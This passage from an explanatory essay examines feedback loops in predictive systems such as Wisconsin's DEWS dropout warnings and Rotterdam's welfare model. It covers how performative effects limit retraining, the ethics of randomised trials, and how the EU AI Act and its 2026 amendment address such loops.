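A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harmful one. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) treated the early findings as showing no effect, a stronger conclusion than the data support. By a rough calculation, the study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cutoff to detect a 4.8-point gain reliably.

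The label could plausibly harm pupils, since former pupils told The Markup that being labelled high-risk gets people written off. The study measures only the combined effect of the label and any extra help, so it can't separate the two. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. The result applies only to pupils near the cutoff and provides little evidence about those at much higher risk.

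The predictions sorted pupils well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group. Yet among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had predicted chances of about 35% and non-White pupils about 60%. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. Perdomo and colleagues also found that choosing pupils by school and district information alone would have worked about as well as using individual scores.

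Comparing successive versions of DEWS would have revealed little about feedback for years, because a warning took about five years to influence a later model. The department trained new models every year, but the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

### Changing people and learning about them

If the warnings did work, they made the records a poorer guide to what happens without them. *Performative Learning Theory*, by Rodemann and colleagues, formalises this conflict. It proves a limit on how much worse a retrained model can do on the whole population than on its own sample. One part of the limit comes from sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions, and a larger sample does not reduce it if that share stays the same.

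The researchers illustrate the result with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). The limit came to about 0.30 on a scale where a model that gives everybody a 50% chance has an error of 0.69. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this, and the changed records for 0.29. The researchers also simulated giving job training to between 1% and 50% of the people in another sample, assuming that it always worked. The guarantee weakened as the employment agency helped more people.

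These are worst-case limits, not measured errors, and a real model might do far better. The German records contained no predictions, so nobody knows whether predictions caused any of the changes. Operators still have good reason to keep their first model and the original data as their best reference point, because the model fitted before anyone reacted has the strongest guarantee. Later data are valuable mainly for estimating how people respond.

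### Objections to randomising

Most of these methods work better when chance decides some cases, but people have good reason to object, because someone may miss out on help through a random draw. Supporters of trials reply, as they do for unproven medical treatments, that nobody loses a known benefit. Wisconsin's labels still had no known benefit after a decade. This argument no longer holds once the evidence is clear, so a trial needs a stopping rule from the start. It never applied to patients who would die without a treatment known to work.

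Lotteries and cutoffs both seem to violate the principle of treating like cases alike. A Wisconsin pupil with a predicted chance of 75.4% got a high-risk label and one with 75.6% did not, although no model is precise enough to distinguish two such pupils. Drawing lots among pupils between, say, 74% and 77% would be no more arbitrary than a cutoff, and schools would learn more from it.

No court could justify jailing a person by lottery, so an operator may randomise only towards leniency, for instance by dropping some investigations at random. Even this can shift risk onto other people, such as victims of crime, and a lenient loan can hurt the borrower who receives it. Random checks also burden innocent people. In the housing-benefit example, about 900 of the 1,000 people checked each year had done nothing wrong. The city could reduce the burden by asking for documents instead of visiting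 homes. However, its targeted checks in the north also fell on a growing number of innocent people, based on a difference in risk that did not exist.

Consent raises practical as well as ethical problems, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. One way round this is to randomise which caseworkers see the score, or which offices get a new version first, so that every applicant still receives a reasoned decision. The results are less precise, however, since chance differences among 20 offices can easily make a modest effect hard to detect.

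### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which the legal database EUR-Lex lists as in force, addresses feedback loops. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide on public benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination,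 especially where outputs influence future inputs. They must then take steps to prevent and mitigate any biases they find.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late, and added Article 4a, which lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This deletion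 rule suits a one-time correction better than a feedback loop, which can recreate the bias each time the system is retrained.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, Article 5(1)(d) | 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias, Article 4a | Summer 2026 |
| Articles 10 and 15(4), for listed uses such as credit, hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
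| Articles 10 and 15(4), for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the duty on feedback loops does not yet bind anyone. The practical meaning of "as far as possible" is also unsettled. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment gave more time without fixing this.

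### What the rules leave out

Article 15(4) applies to systems that "continue to learn", which most naturally describes a model that updates itself in use. Staff instead fitted new versions of Rotterdam's welfare model and DEWS each year, and each version then stayed fixed, but the feedback loop through the training data was the same. Article 10 partly fills this gap because its duties apply whenever developers use a training set, including the one for next year's version. But checking a dataset for bias is a narrower task than designing the whole system so that its decisions do not distort later data.

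The high-risk rules also exempt systems already in use until their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether a routine yearly refit counts as such a change. However, the original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Other loops involve no learning. A fixed lending model can push borrowers into default year after year, and several lenders can together destabilise a market even if each one's model looks safe on its own. Forecasts of where crime will happen, such as PredPol's, fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals, and the list of high-risk police uses does not name them either.

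The Act will also require developers to monitor how high-risk systems perform in use. It does not require a comparison group, and without one, monitoring can show that a recorded rate has changed but often not why. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and could use that guidance to recommend comparison groups.
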